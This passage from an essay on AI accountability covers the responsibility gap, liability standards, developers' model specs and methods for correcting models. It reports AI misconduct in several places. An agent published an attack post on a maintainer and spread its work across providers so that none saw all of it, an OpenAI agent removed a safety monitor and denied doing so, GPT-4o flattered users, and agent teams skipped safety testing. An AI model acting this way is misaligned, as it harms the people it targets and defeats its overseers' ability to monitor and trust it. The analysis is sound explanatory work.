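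Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, starts from a grimmer case. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken its target. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom to try instead:

1. Using a weapon in war is ethical only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
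2. The programmers cannot, unless they were negligent, because an autonomous weapon's choices are no more theirs than a grown child's are its parents'.
3. The commanding officer cannot, because the officer's orders do not determine which targets the weapon chooses.
4. The weapon cannot, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires something that can suffer.
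5. There is nobody else.
6. So using such weapons in war is unethical.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect for the enemy. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. After ruling out the programmers, the officer and the weapon as the responsible party, he compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too young to understand the moral weight of what they do. He thinks autonomous weapons could stay in the same position for a long time.

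Sparrow does not apply the argument to existing weapons that use computers. He sees these as more like artillery, where the officer who gives the order accepts that shells may land in the wrong place. He also allows that an army could insist on holding the officer responsible for an autonomous weapon, but this would risk treating the officer unjustly.

### Negligence, blank cheques and the choice to deploy

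One reply is that what looks like a gap is usually negligence. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter on military AI, attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and denies that it is inherent in the technology. This contradicts Matthias's second premise, that there are some harms no one can predict or prevent. It also means that Sparrow's programmers may be responsible after all, since he excuses them only if they took care.

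The reply is often right. OpenAI's staff had seen agents passing messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the company had monitoring tools that it did not switch on. The boiler firm could have expected neighbours with the same heating system to send similar complaints. Even the lift company knew that a system learning by trial and error would eventually strand somebody. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But a driver who speeds past a school every afternoon can be blamed for hitting a child without having known which child would step out.

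The reply goes too far if it is applied to every case. Sparrow's example assumes that everyone took care, and careful people are sometimes surprised anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and found it spreading much faster than expected. Hardly anyone had dealt with a worm before, so it is debatable whether the programmer was careless. Nobody could offer the same excuse today. Each publicised failure makes similar ones easier to foresee, so this part of the gap should shrink with experience, though new kinds of system will keep reopening it.

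Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in war. They propose that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, even without any other causal link to it. This conflicts with Sparrow's third premise, that the officer cannot justly bear responsibility, because an officer who volunteered has much less cause to complain of unfairness. It also conflicts with Matthias's first premise, because it bases responsibility on consent instead of control.

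Consent can make someone liable. A guarantor who signs for a friend's rent owes the money without having caused the arrears. It is harder to take on blame by signing. In a later article, *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, Champagne argues that being held responsible is not the same as being responsible. If a whole country accuses a tourist of spying, the tourist still does not know where the secret briefcase is. Champagne uses the example against people who want to blame robots, and still defends the blank cheque because it ensures that a human being ultimately bears the consequences. But the example also raises a problem for holding the officer responsible, because the officer's signature cannot supply the robot's reason for bombing the prisoners, which Sparrow thought the families were owed.

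The proposal therefore finds someone to pay or to accept a penalty. It could also secure an explanation if the officer promised to investigate and had the power to do so. It does not make the officer guilty of the killing. The requirement of high standing also matters, because a senior officer can refuse to use the weapon. If the housing association asked a junior member of staff without that power to sign for its agent, it would only be choosing in advance whom to blame.

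A simpler reply does not require a signature. People decide to use an unpredictable system, and they can answer for that decision even if nobody controlled the particular act. On this view, Matthias is wrong to assume in his first premise that people must control the act before they have anything to answer for, and Sparrow's officer has a decision to defend.

Sparrow considers something close to this and finds it an odd way to treat a smart weapon. If autonomy only meant unpredictability, a more autonomous weapon would be less reliable, yet armies buy these weapons because they believe them to be more reliable. But an officer who believed this can at least explain why. Sparrow's own conclusion also depends on there being a decision to deploy that we can judge, because if deploying these weapons is unethical, whoever deploys one has done something wrong.

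The weakness of this reply is that the officer answers only for taking a risk, which may be a much smaller wrong than killing prisoners, or no wrong at all if the risk was reasonable. Despite this gap in blame, there can still be accountability as Bovens defined it, because a forum can demand an explanation, judge it and find no fault. The daughter could ask why the association let software close heating requests in January without a check. The association would owe her an answer even if nobody there had foreseen this particular mistake.

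### Bugs, scapegoats and owners

People who ought to answer for an AI system's behaviour have familiar ways to avoid doing so. In 1996 Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, and in 2022 Cooper and colleagues applied them to machine learning.

The best-known difficulty in finding someone who can answer is the problem of many hands. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in late 2018 and early 2019, investigators pointed to design errors, human errors, organisational culture and poor training, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Anyone involved could truthfully say that the crashes had other causes too.

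A second barrier is blaming the harm on a bug, as if software errors were beyond anyone's control. This excuse is easier to make for learning systems, because everyone knows that their error rate will never reach zero. But somebody still decided how much testing was enough and what the system could do without supervision. Another barrier is scapegoating, which puts the blame on a convenient person. The last barrier is ownership without liability. The software firm collects a monthly fee, but its terms of service disclaim responsibility for what the agent does.

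The easiest person to blame is often the human operator closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compared this person to the part of a car that is built to buckle in a crash. The operator takes the blame for a system they barely control, which partly shields the organisation behind it.

One of the operators of the Therac-25 radiation machine could easily have become such a crumple zone. She testified that the machine produced so many cryptic error messages, most of them irrelevant to patients' safety, that she had got used to ignoring them. She therefore failed to notice when it was set to give an overdose. Someone looking only at the last few minutes might call that carelessness, but she had formed the habit over the previous months, which is a reason to talk to the people who designed the messages.

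Too much trust can do the same damage. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried an advanced automated defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. Two nearby warships had identified the plane correctly, but their captains did not dispute the *Vincennes*'s identification because they assumed its equipment gave it better information.

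This is a problem for anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard. Suppose the housing association now has a clerk confirm every heating request before the agent closes it. If the clerk gets four hundred a day and sees only the agent's summaries, the association has added someone to blame but not much of a check. The clerk would need access to the original requests, time to read them and permission to say no.

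### An agent with no visible owner

All of these obstacles arise even when a forum can find the people involved. In February 2026, a software developer named Scott Shambaugh could not find the people involved in his case.

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement, which Willison (2026) thought was clearly the work of an AI. Shambaugh turned it down. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had written up this task as practice for beginners. The agent, which also went by MJ Rathbun, was running on OpenClaw, open-source software for operating AI agents. It replied with a link to a post it had published accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

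In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog rather than to his account. His record of the agent's activity shows it working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the 1,100-word attack on him eight hours in. No one claimed the agent, and it went on submitting code to other projects.

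Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. According to messages Shambaugh published, the operator called the whole thing a social experiment. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it was doing. When it reported comments on its code, the operator usually told it something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the angry reaction, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running.

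OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a plain text file called SOUL.md, which the agent can edit. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, to support free speech, and not to be an asshole. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. Nobody can verify the operator's story, but Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human had been posing as an AI.

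Even if the story is true, it is a poor example of Matthias's gap. The operator neither controlled the post nor knew about it, having told the agent not to ask and chosen not to look. The agent later argued in a comment that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. But an operator can also require approval before anything goes online, take away the agent's accounts or switch it off. After Shambaugh asked the operator to shut this agent down, its account went quiet. Shambaugh's problem was that the operator was unnamed.

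### Whether accountability is ever impossible

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) use the incident to support a stronger claim, that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". In their view, being accountable is a status, like being a company director, that institutions give to those they expect to be capable of holding it. If an arrangement contains no suitable candidate, no one can be given that status.

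They began with a database search of the academic literature in March 2026, which returned 472 results. After following up citations, they selected 15 papers for close analysis. They then went back to 27 interviews with AI professionals, recorded for a broader project on accountability. Thirteen of the interviewees had technical jobs, seven worked in law, and seven worked on the social side of AI. The researchers sorted the obstacles they found into nine categories and 20 themes, and turned each theme into a diagnostic question.

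Some questions are about the structure around a system, such as whether a particular person in the organisation is accountable and whether the law is clear. Others are about the technology, such as whether anyone can trace an outcome to a decision or keep up with the system's speed. The rest are about attitudes and incentives, including blame-shifting and the pursuit of profit.

The researchers also found eight ways one category contributes to another. For example, spreading work across many companies makes a system harder to trace and gives each company someone else to blame. Commercial secrecy makes tracing the system even harder.

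Practitioners often did not know about the professional standards that applied to them, a problem that appeared in 20 interview passages but in none from the literature. Academics discussed companies portraying AI as too complex to govern much more than practitioners did, in 27 passages compared with four. Practitioners may not notice such talk, or may take it for granted.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied the 20 questions to OpenClaw, using its public documentation, Shambaugh's account and a security analysis. They detected 17 of the 20 conditions. The project had hundreds of contributors and no designated owner, its licence disclaimed liability, and agents could rewrite their own personality files. They did not detect automation bias, claims that the system was too complex to govern, or pressure for profit. They were also struck that the agent had a human-seeming identity while the human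 behind it was invisible. Observers had nobody but the agent to hold responsible, and the open-source community became the forum by default, with no formal power over anyone.

The score of 17 out of 20 is hard to interpret. The questions include whether the system is a legal person, whether it has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand or experience consequences. A toaster would fail all three, but its manufacturer might still be easy to sue. Other answers depend on whether one considers OpenClaw as a whole or a particular agent. The researchers found that nobody had the authority to intervene, because OpenClaw has no central off switch, yet the operator of this agent evidently had one. They acknowledge that they tested a single, unusually autonomous system, so the high score may partly reflect their choice of case.

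Nguyen and colleagues also call accountability impossible only while the arrangement stays as it is. They accept that organisations could remove some of the conditions that prevent it with existing measures, such as naming a responsible person, and that new rules or incentives would remove most of the others. The only conditions that are strictly impossible to remove are those involving capacities AI systems lack, such as remorse. Even for these, they suggest making a human liable regardless of fault or restricting where the system may operate. One of their interviewees made a similar point about liability, saying, "If a dog bites you, you are not going to sue the dog."

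So their evidence supports the claim that a present-day AI agent cannot be held accountable in place of its owner. It does not show that any arrangement leaves no human who could ever be held accountable. Their framework is more persuasive about timing. Once an anonymous operator has deleted the records and disappeared, it may be impossible to trace them, whereas a rule requiring agents to be registered to an identifiable operator could have established who was responsible before the agent published anything.

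### Teams of agents

Nguyen and colleagues list agents that create other agents as one of the things that make responsibility harder to trace. Dividing work among agents can also change how well they behave. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to build software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The researchers designed these goals to conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching enough of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. With the others discharged at $500 each, the average came to $1,445. The agents therefore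 had to decide how much safety to give up for the budget.

Each team had a project manager, which split the job into eight parts, and eight coders that could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, software written by teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than software written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A model's record on its own, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

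The researchers attribute the safety gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Coders concentrated on their own parts, and teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it was missing sick patients or try to fix it. The researchers estimated that these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task. A Claude model identified the behaviours from the transcripts. It had each run's final result beforehand, but it had to support every judgement with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

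Peer review did not reliably help on the sepsis task, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help there either. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, though unevenly across models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document from the project manager stating what the finished system had to achieve. This combination brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of single agents and did nearly as well on the news task for all but one model.

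These results come from one company's models, but they fit what Nissenbaum and Elish observed about people. Making all eight coders responsible did little, and the safety lead had the authority that a human crumple zone lacks. But the safety lead is still software, so an injured patient would have to question the people who set up the team, and ask whether they had assigned any agent to check the work as a whole.

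## The standards an AI system's conduct is judged by

Even if the people who set up such a team answered all the patient's questions, she might still not know whether they had done anything wrong, because that depends on how much checking was enough. A forum cannot judge conduct without a standard, meaning a rule or benchmark to compare it with.

Sometimes the standard is obvious. In 2024, New York City launched a chatbot called MyCity to advise small business owners. It told them that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). Anyone could check those answers against the law and see that they were wrong.

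Other cases are harder. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an AI agent that answers customers' questions about medicines, and a mother asks how many millilitres of liquid paracetamol to give her two-year-old. The liquid comes in two strengths, one about twice as concentrated as the other. The chain's records show that she bought the weaker one in the spring, so the agent gives the correct dose for that strength. But she is using the stronger one, which she bought elsewhere for an older child. She follows the advice for three days, and the child needs hospital treatment for liver damage.

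### A careful pharmacist

In negligence law, which deals with carelessness, courts usually ask how a reasonable person would have behaved in the defendant's place, and trying hard is no defence. A reasonable pharmacist would have asked which bottle the mother had, so by this standard the agent's answer was careless. A neighbour who gave the same answer might escape criticism, because people expect less of neighbours than of pharmacists.

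*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that nobody should owe less care because they have replaced a person with software. If the law demands the highest care of a trustee or financial adviser, a company that automates the job should owe the same. On this view, a pharmacy chain that puts an AI agent behind the counter has to meet the standard of care expected of a pharmacist, even if the chain argues that its agent is closer to a neighbour or a leaflet.

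The comparison with a pharmacist is inexact. The agent had purchase records that a pharmacist might not have checked, but it could not see the bottle. An agent that fails to ask about the bottle may also repeat the mistake in every branch on the same evening, whereas a pharmacist who forgets to ask endangers a few customers.

### The reasonable computer

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) argues that the law should compare machines with people, and eventually people with machines. Under American law, as Abbott reads it, a person who injures someone is usually liable only for unreasonable conduct, but the supplier of a machine that causes the same injury is probably strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. He thinks this difference discourages automation even where automation would save lives. His main example is driving, since human error plays a part in 94 per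 cent of American road crashes.

He therefore proposed that a supplier should face only a negligence test if it can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person. The court would examine what the machine did rather than how it was designed, and the supplier would still pay any damages. Once machines were safer than people and practical to use in their place, courts would judge people by what a computer would have done. People could still drive or diagnose, but at their own risk, because their best efforts might no longer meet the standard. In time, courts would also compare machines with other machines.

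Suppose the pharmacy chain proves that its agent makes a third as many dosing errors as its pharmacists do. Under Abbott's proposal, that would spare the chain strict liability, but it would not win the case. The court would still judge this particular answer, and a good average record would not excuse it, because a reasonable pharmacist would have asked about the bottle.

Comparing the agent with other AI systems could produce a different verdict. The agent fell short if most pharmacy agents ask about the strength when they get the same question, but it passes if they all rely on the purchase records, even though the whole industry may be careless. Abbott cites a 1974 American ruling that eye doctors could be liable for failing to test for glaucoma even though their profession did not expect the test. A court could treat an industry's habits with the same suspicion. It would also have to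 decide whether to compare the agent with a typical system or the best one available, and the answer could change within months as developers release new models.

### The care taken by the people behind it

Ayres and Balkin would focus on the people who produced an AI system rather than on its output. Their example is a language model that produces a list of made-up crimes for a real person. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it does not research a topic before writing about it. The model's designers should take reasonable care in choosing training material, filtering harmful output, testing for risks and updating the system as new problems appear. They should also warn users, but a warning would not excuse poor design.

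Ayres and Balkin also expect users to take some care. With current models, someone who wants to publish a chatbot's accusation should check it first. By the same reasoning, perhaps the mother should have read the label, but a pharmacy that invites questions about doses has little ground to object that she trusted the answer.

American lawyers often describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. In its modern form, someone owes a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

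B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P₀ is the probability of harm without it, P₁ is the probability with it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose the agent answers 400,000 questions a year about children's doses, and ten in every million answers lead to a serious overdose. Each overdose causes a loss of £200,000. Making the agent ask which bottle the parent has would cost 10p per question, mostly in engineering work and customers' time, and would reduce the risk to 2.5 in a million. Having a pharmacist review each answer would cost £1 and catch four-fifths of the remaining errors.

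| Precaution | Cost per question (B) | Reduction in risk (P₀ − P₁) | Expected loss avoided | Does the chain owe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks about the bottle | £0.10 | 7.5 in a million | £1.50 | Yes |
| A pharmacist reviews answers, with no other precaution | £1.00 | 8 in a million | £1.60 | Yes |
| A pharmacist reviews answers from an agent that already asks | £1.00 | 2 in a million | £0.40 | No |

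Over a year, asking about the bottle would cost £40,000 and prevent £600,000 of harm, so a chain that didn't ask was careless. The pharmacist's review costs more, and is worth paying for only if the chain does not already ask about the bottle.

Now suppose the chain had told the agent to ask, tested it on 20,000 sample conversations and found no failures, but the agent skipped the question this time. The chain may well have taken reasonable care, but the mother received the same advice, and it still falls short of what a pharmacist would have said.

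The inputs to the formula are often uncertain. A developer can put an agent through thousands of test conversations, which nobody can do with a pharmacist, but the tests may not resemble what worried parents ask. Someone also has to put a monetary value on damage to a child's liver. If the agent becomes so cautious that it refuses to discuss doses at all, the harm to parents who then have to guess belongs in B.

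The probabilities also depend on what the developer could have foreseen. Matthias raised this problem with his example of the lift, and Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, expected it to strain negligence law. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that developers should not escape responsibility just because the particular way the harm came about was new or obscure. Even if nobody predicted that the pharmacy's agent would rely on an old receipt, the developer could easily have foreseen that a family might have two bottles in the cupboard.

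Courts and legislators can apply different standards to different AI systems. Ken Abraham and Cathy Sharkey, in an abstract that Robinette posted on a law blog, argue that negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation each suit different uses of AI or different harms. Three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center would classify systems by how much risk they pose and whether anyone can answer for them, an approach borrowed from medieval English law on animals. In Farrar's account of their scheme, MyCity is like a Pomeranian, while a system that helps prioritise emergency patients is like a pit bull and needs closer regulation. The pharmacy agent only gives advice, as MyCity did, but a wrong dose can kill, so it probably needs closer regulation too.

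### Conduct without intention

Unlike the standards so far, many legal and moral standards depend on what someone intended. A nurse who knowingly gives an overdose does something much worse than one who misreads a label. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If software has no intentions, it can never meet such a test. Ayres and Balkin worry that companies could therefore avoid liability by using software for work that people used to do.

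Ayres and Balkin propose two ways to apply legal rules that depend on a person's state of mind to AI programs. If a rule requires intention, the law should presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. If a person would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, those who design, maintain and use the program should be liable for failing to take reasonable care. Responsibility always rests with people or companies, whom Ayres and Balkin regard as the real parties to any dispute about technology.

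This holds AI companies to a stricter standard than human speakers. A newspaper columnist could make an honest but careless mistake about a politician without being liable, while the developer of a chatbot that wrote the same sentence could be liable for careless design. Ayres and Balkin defend the difference by arguing that the law considers intentions in speech cases largely to protect liberty, because people who fear punishment for innocent mistakes may keep quiet. Current AI programs have no liberty to protect and do not censor themselves out of fear.

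Developers who fear lawsuits, however, might make their AI systems too cautious. A pharmacy chain, for example, can tell its agent to refuse every question about doses. Ayres and Balkin reply, in discussing free speech, that the public's interest in hearing things does not change the standard for human speakers, so it should not lower the standard for AI. This is a fair point about speech law, but it does not help a parent who needs to know a child's dose at night.

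Ayres and Balkin's presumption about intention also seems too broad. Under the rule they cite for people, a result counts as intended if the actor knew it was certain or substantially certain to follow, but they extend this to consequences that are merely foreseeable. Occasional overdoses are foreseeable for any agent that gives out doses, so the presumption, taken literally, would treat the paracetamol mistake as a deliberate poisoning. They would ascribe intentions only "where necessary", and negligence would probably be enough here, but they do not explain where the presumption should stop.

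A more basic objection is that some AI systems may now have something close enough to intentions for the law to use. Ayres and Balkin limited their claim to the programs that existed in 2024. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point to experiments in which agents kept pursuing goals and developed their own strategies. They propose weighing several factors to decide when an agent's conduct should count as intentional for a particular legal purpose. This would not make the agent a legal person. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they separate the question of who has rights from how the law assigns intent and responsibility.

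Suppose instead that the pharmacy agent's written reasoning shows it realised the mother might have the stronger bottle, but did not ask because extra questions lower its customer satisfaction score. The advice and the injury are the same, but this agent knowingly took a risk with a child's health. Ayres and Balkin could still call the chain careless for rewarding satisfaction so heavily. Gervais and Nay's approach might allow a court to treat the conduct as reckless, which could lead to a heavier penalty. Whether that would be fair depends on whether an agent's reasoning should count against a company whose staff never shared it. There is some precedent, since employers are sometimes liable for an employee's deliberate wrongs.

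The same difficulty affects a more direct proposal, made in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), to design agents to obey human laws. Many of these laws forbid acts only when someone does them knowingly or on purpose, so an agent cannot simply follow them until someone decides what would count as its knowledge or purpose.

### What developers publish

A developer's own description of how its models should behave differs from other benchmarks because the party being judged wrote it. OpenAI has published eight versions of its Model Spec since May 2024, most recently on 29 October 2026. The Spec gives each principle a level of authority. Nothing in a conversation can override a root principle, but companies building products can change some lower-level principles, and users can change others.

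OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave incorrect medication dosages as an example of an "execution error", in which the model understands its task but does it badly. It listed these errors separately from cases in which the model pursues the wrong goal, but the October 2026 revision combines the two as "failures originating with GPT". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, would have kept them separate. He has a good case, at least for accountability, because the distinction is much like the one between an agent that overlooks the second bottle and one that ignores it to protect its score.

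OpenAI added a root principle on human oversight when it revised its Model Spec, according to a comparison by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). GPT must accept that its judgement can be wrong even when it is confident. It must cooperate when people with the proper authority monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and it must not hide or falsify relevant information. If it notices signs of dangerous or hidden behaviour, it should report them through whatever legitimate channels it has.

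Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes that GPT should also be truthful about what it knows and does. A German summary, KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), describes new guidance on using memories and records. When a matter is unclear or sensitive, GPT should state its assumption or ask. If asked how it used memories or records, it should answer fully and accurately.

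If the pharmacy agent runs on GPT, it broke this guidance by relying on the old purchase without saying so. When the mother comes back to ask what happened, it should tell her about the record it used. If the chain had told the agent never to ask follow-up questions, the agent could still have stated its assumption. But not asking might then have been acceptable for the model, though careless of the chain, because the Spec generally requires GPT to obey the companies that build on it, within OpenAI's limits.

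Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution has a few firm rules for especially dangerous matters but relies more on explaining reasons and describing a character. Mowshowitz likewise contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on virtue. Anthropic suggests that Claude consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, so the comparison with a human is part of the model's instructions. Anthropic also recognises that copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so their mistakes can multiply.

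Anthropic wants Claude to care about the consequences of its actions, and to own its mistakes and learn from them without excessive anxiety or perfectionism. It also asks Claude to prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight, partly because training may have given the model mistaken beliefs or flawed values that it cannot detect. If the pharmacy agent ran on Claude, it should have asked about the bottle, as a conscientious professional would, and admitted the error plainly afterwards. Admitting it could help the doctors treat the child, but the agent cannot compensate the family, and neither document requires its developer to do so.

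### A rulebook its author can rewrite

OpenAI writes the Model Spec, trains its models to follow it and decides when to revise it. One of the goals it listed in 2025 was protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. In October 2026 it moved the principle on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference.

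OpenAI also states that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. That would break a root principle under the new text. But OpenAI decides what follows from such a breach, unless an outside body has its own standard to apply.

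Even so, outsiders can use the Spec. OpenAI keeps earlier versions online with a record of changes, so a forum can judge a model by the text in force when it acted. Anyone may copy the Spec freely, and a customer could write a particular version into a contract, which OpenAI could not then change without the customer's agreement. A court could also treat the Spec much as it might a pharmacy's staff handbook. A handbook that tells staff to check the bottle is evidence that the pharmacy knew about the risk, but following a lax handbook would not prove that the pharmacy had been careful.

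This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, since a precise promise is easier to hold against them. Independent guidance could make vagueness easier to notice, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little of it and makes its own recommendations to governments and companies. OpenAI has asked the public where it disagrees with the new Spec, so the mother could object. She could not make the company reply, but a court hearing a negligence claim could require the pharmacy chain to answer her.

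## What retraining and other corrections do to a model

The pharmacy chain would probably tell the court that the developer had since retrained the agent. How reassuring that is depends on what the retraining changed. Retraining adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to calculate how likely each possible next word is. Engineers rarely know which weights produced a particular mistake, so they usually cannot remove the mistake by changing those weights alone.

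### One penalty, step by step

Developers often correct a model through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests or another AI model. In its simplest form, the policy gradient, the adjustment is:

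θ ← θ + α × R × ∇log π(a)

θ stands for the weights, *a* for what the model did, and π(a) for the probability the model gave it. R is the score, and α is the step size, which sets how far the weights move. The symbol ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights that raises log π(a) fastest. The weights move in that direction if the score is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

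Suppose the pharmacy agent has two options when a parent asks about a dose. It can ask which bottle the parent has, or take the shortcut of relying on the purchase record. Suppose too that a single weight controls the choice, and that the probability of the shortcut is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The weight starts at 0, which makes the probability 0.5. A penalty then works like this:

1. The agent takes the shortcut.
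2. The grader gives it a score of −1.
3. In this example the slope of log π(a) is 1 minus the probability of the shortcut, or 0.5. With a step size of 1, the weight moves by 1 × (−1) × 0.5, from 0 to −0.5.
4. The probability of the shortcut is now 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 0.38.

If the agent took the shortcut again, a second penalty would lower the probability to about 0.25, and a third to about 0.13. The grader may have had a good reason for the score, such as a child in hospital, but only the score affects the weights.

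If the agent had asked about the bottle and scored 0, the weight would have stayed where it was. A penalty can therefore act only on things the model does during training, which makes rare faults hard to train away. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts this into an equation borrowed from population genetics:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

L is the log-odds of a behaviour, the logarithm of π/(1 − π), where π is the behaviour's probability. The equation gives the rate at which L changes. The constant κη depends on the training method, and g measures how much better the behaviour scores than the alternatives, so g is negative when the grader penalises the behaviour. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 for a behaviour that appears half the time and about 0.001 for one that appears once in a thousand attempts, so the same penalty changes the rare behaviour's log-odds about 250 times more slowly.

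Beam's developers fitted the constant on one training run and used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.79. The developers could also predict how far a change in the reward would suppress misbehaviour, so a developer can sometimes estimate the effect of a penalty before applying it.

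Developers can also show the model what to do instead of waiting for it to go wrong. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example conversations and adjust the weights to make each word of the good answers more likely. This can teach the agent to ask about the bottle even if it would hardly ever have asked on its own. The examples can also include reasons, which matters.

### Corrections that leave the weights alone

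The pharmacy chain could change the model's behaviour without retraining it, for example by adding an instruction to ask about the strength, which would take effect the same day. Instructions can be very effective, and they helped to cut the rate of attacks in OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face incident. But the model may still overlook an instruction, particularly in a long conversation, and its tendency to take the shortcut returns if someone deletes the line. The instruction also doesn't help other companies that use the same model.

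A filter could hold back any answer that gives a dose without mentioning a strength. It works even when the agent doesn't follow its instructions, but it catches only mistakes that its designers can describe. This filter would let through an answer that named the wrong strength.

Restricting an agent's permissions is more reliable than retraining it. An agent with no access to purchase records cannot rely on an old receipt, however it was trained. But it also cannot notice that a medicine the customer bought last week reacts badly with today's, and it could still guess the strength of a medicine.

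Rolling back an update to a model removes any fault the update introduced, but it also removes the update's improvements and doesn't fix faults the model already had.

In April 2025 OpenAI used two of these corrections on GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users found that an update, fully released on 25 April, made the model flatter them and encourage bad ideas. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

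In a post-mortem published on 2 May, OpenAI blamed a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage and released the update.

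So the flattery came from the same kind of training that developers use to correct models. The rollback dealt with it quickly, and OpenAI did not have to understand the cause first. But a rollback could not remove any tendency to flatter that the earlier version already had, or prevent the same problem in the next update. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI said it would change how it tests and approves releases.

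### Removing what a model has learned

Unlearning is an attempt to remove unwanted information that a model has learned, such as the contents of a patient's leaked medical notes. A simple method reverses the sign of the ordinary training updates, so that the model becomes less likely to produce the words of the notes. The surest method is to train a new model on data without the notes, but this is extremely expensive for a large model.

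It is hard to tell whether a model has lost a piece of knowledge or only stopped expressing it. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this by retraining models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts on some of those facts. They chose facts that nobody could work out from one another, so a model that had really lost the rest should not have recovered them. With the unlearning methods they tested, retraining restored 88 per cent of the original accuracy on the remaining facts.

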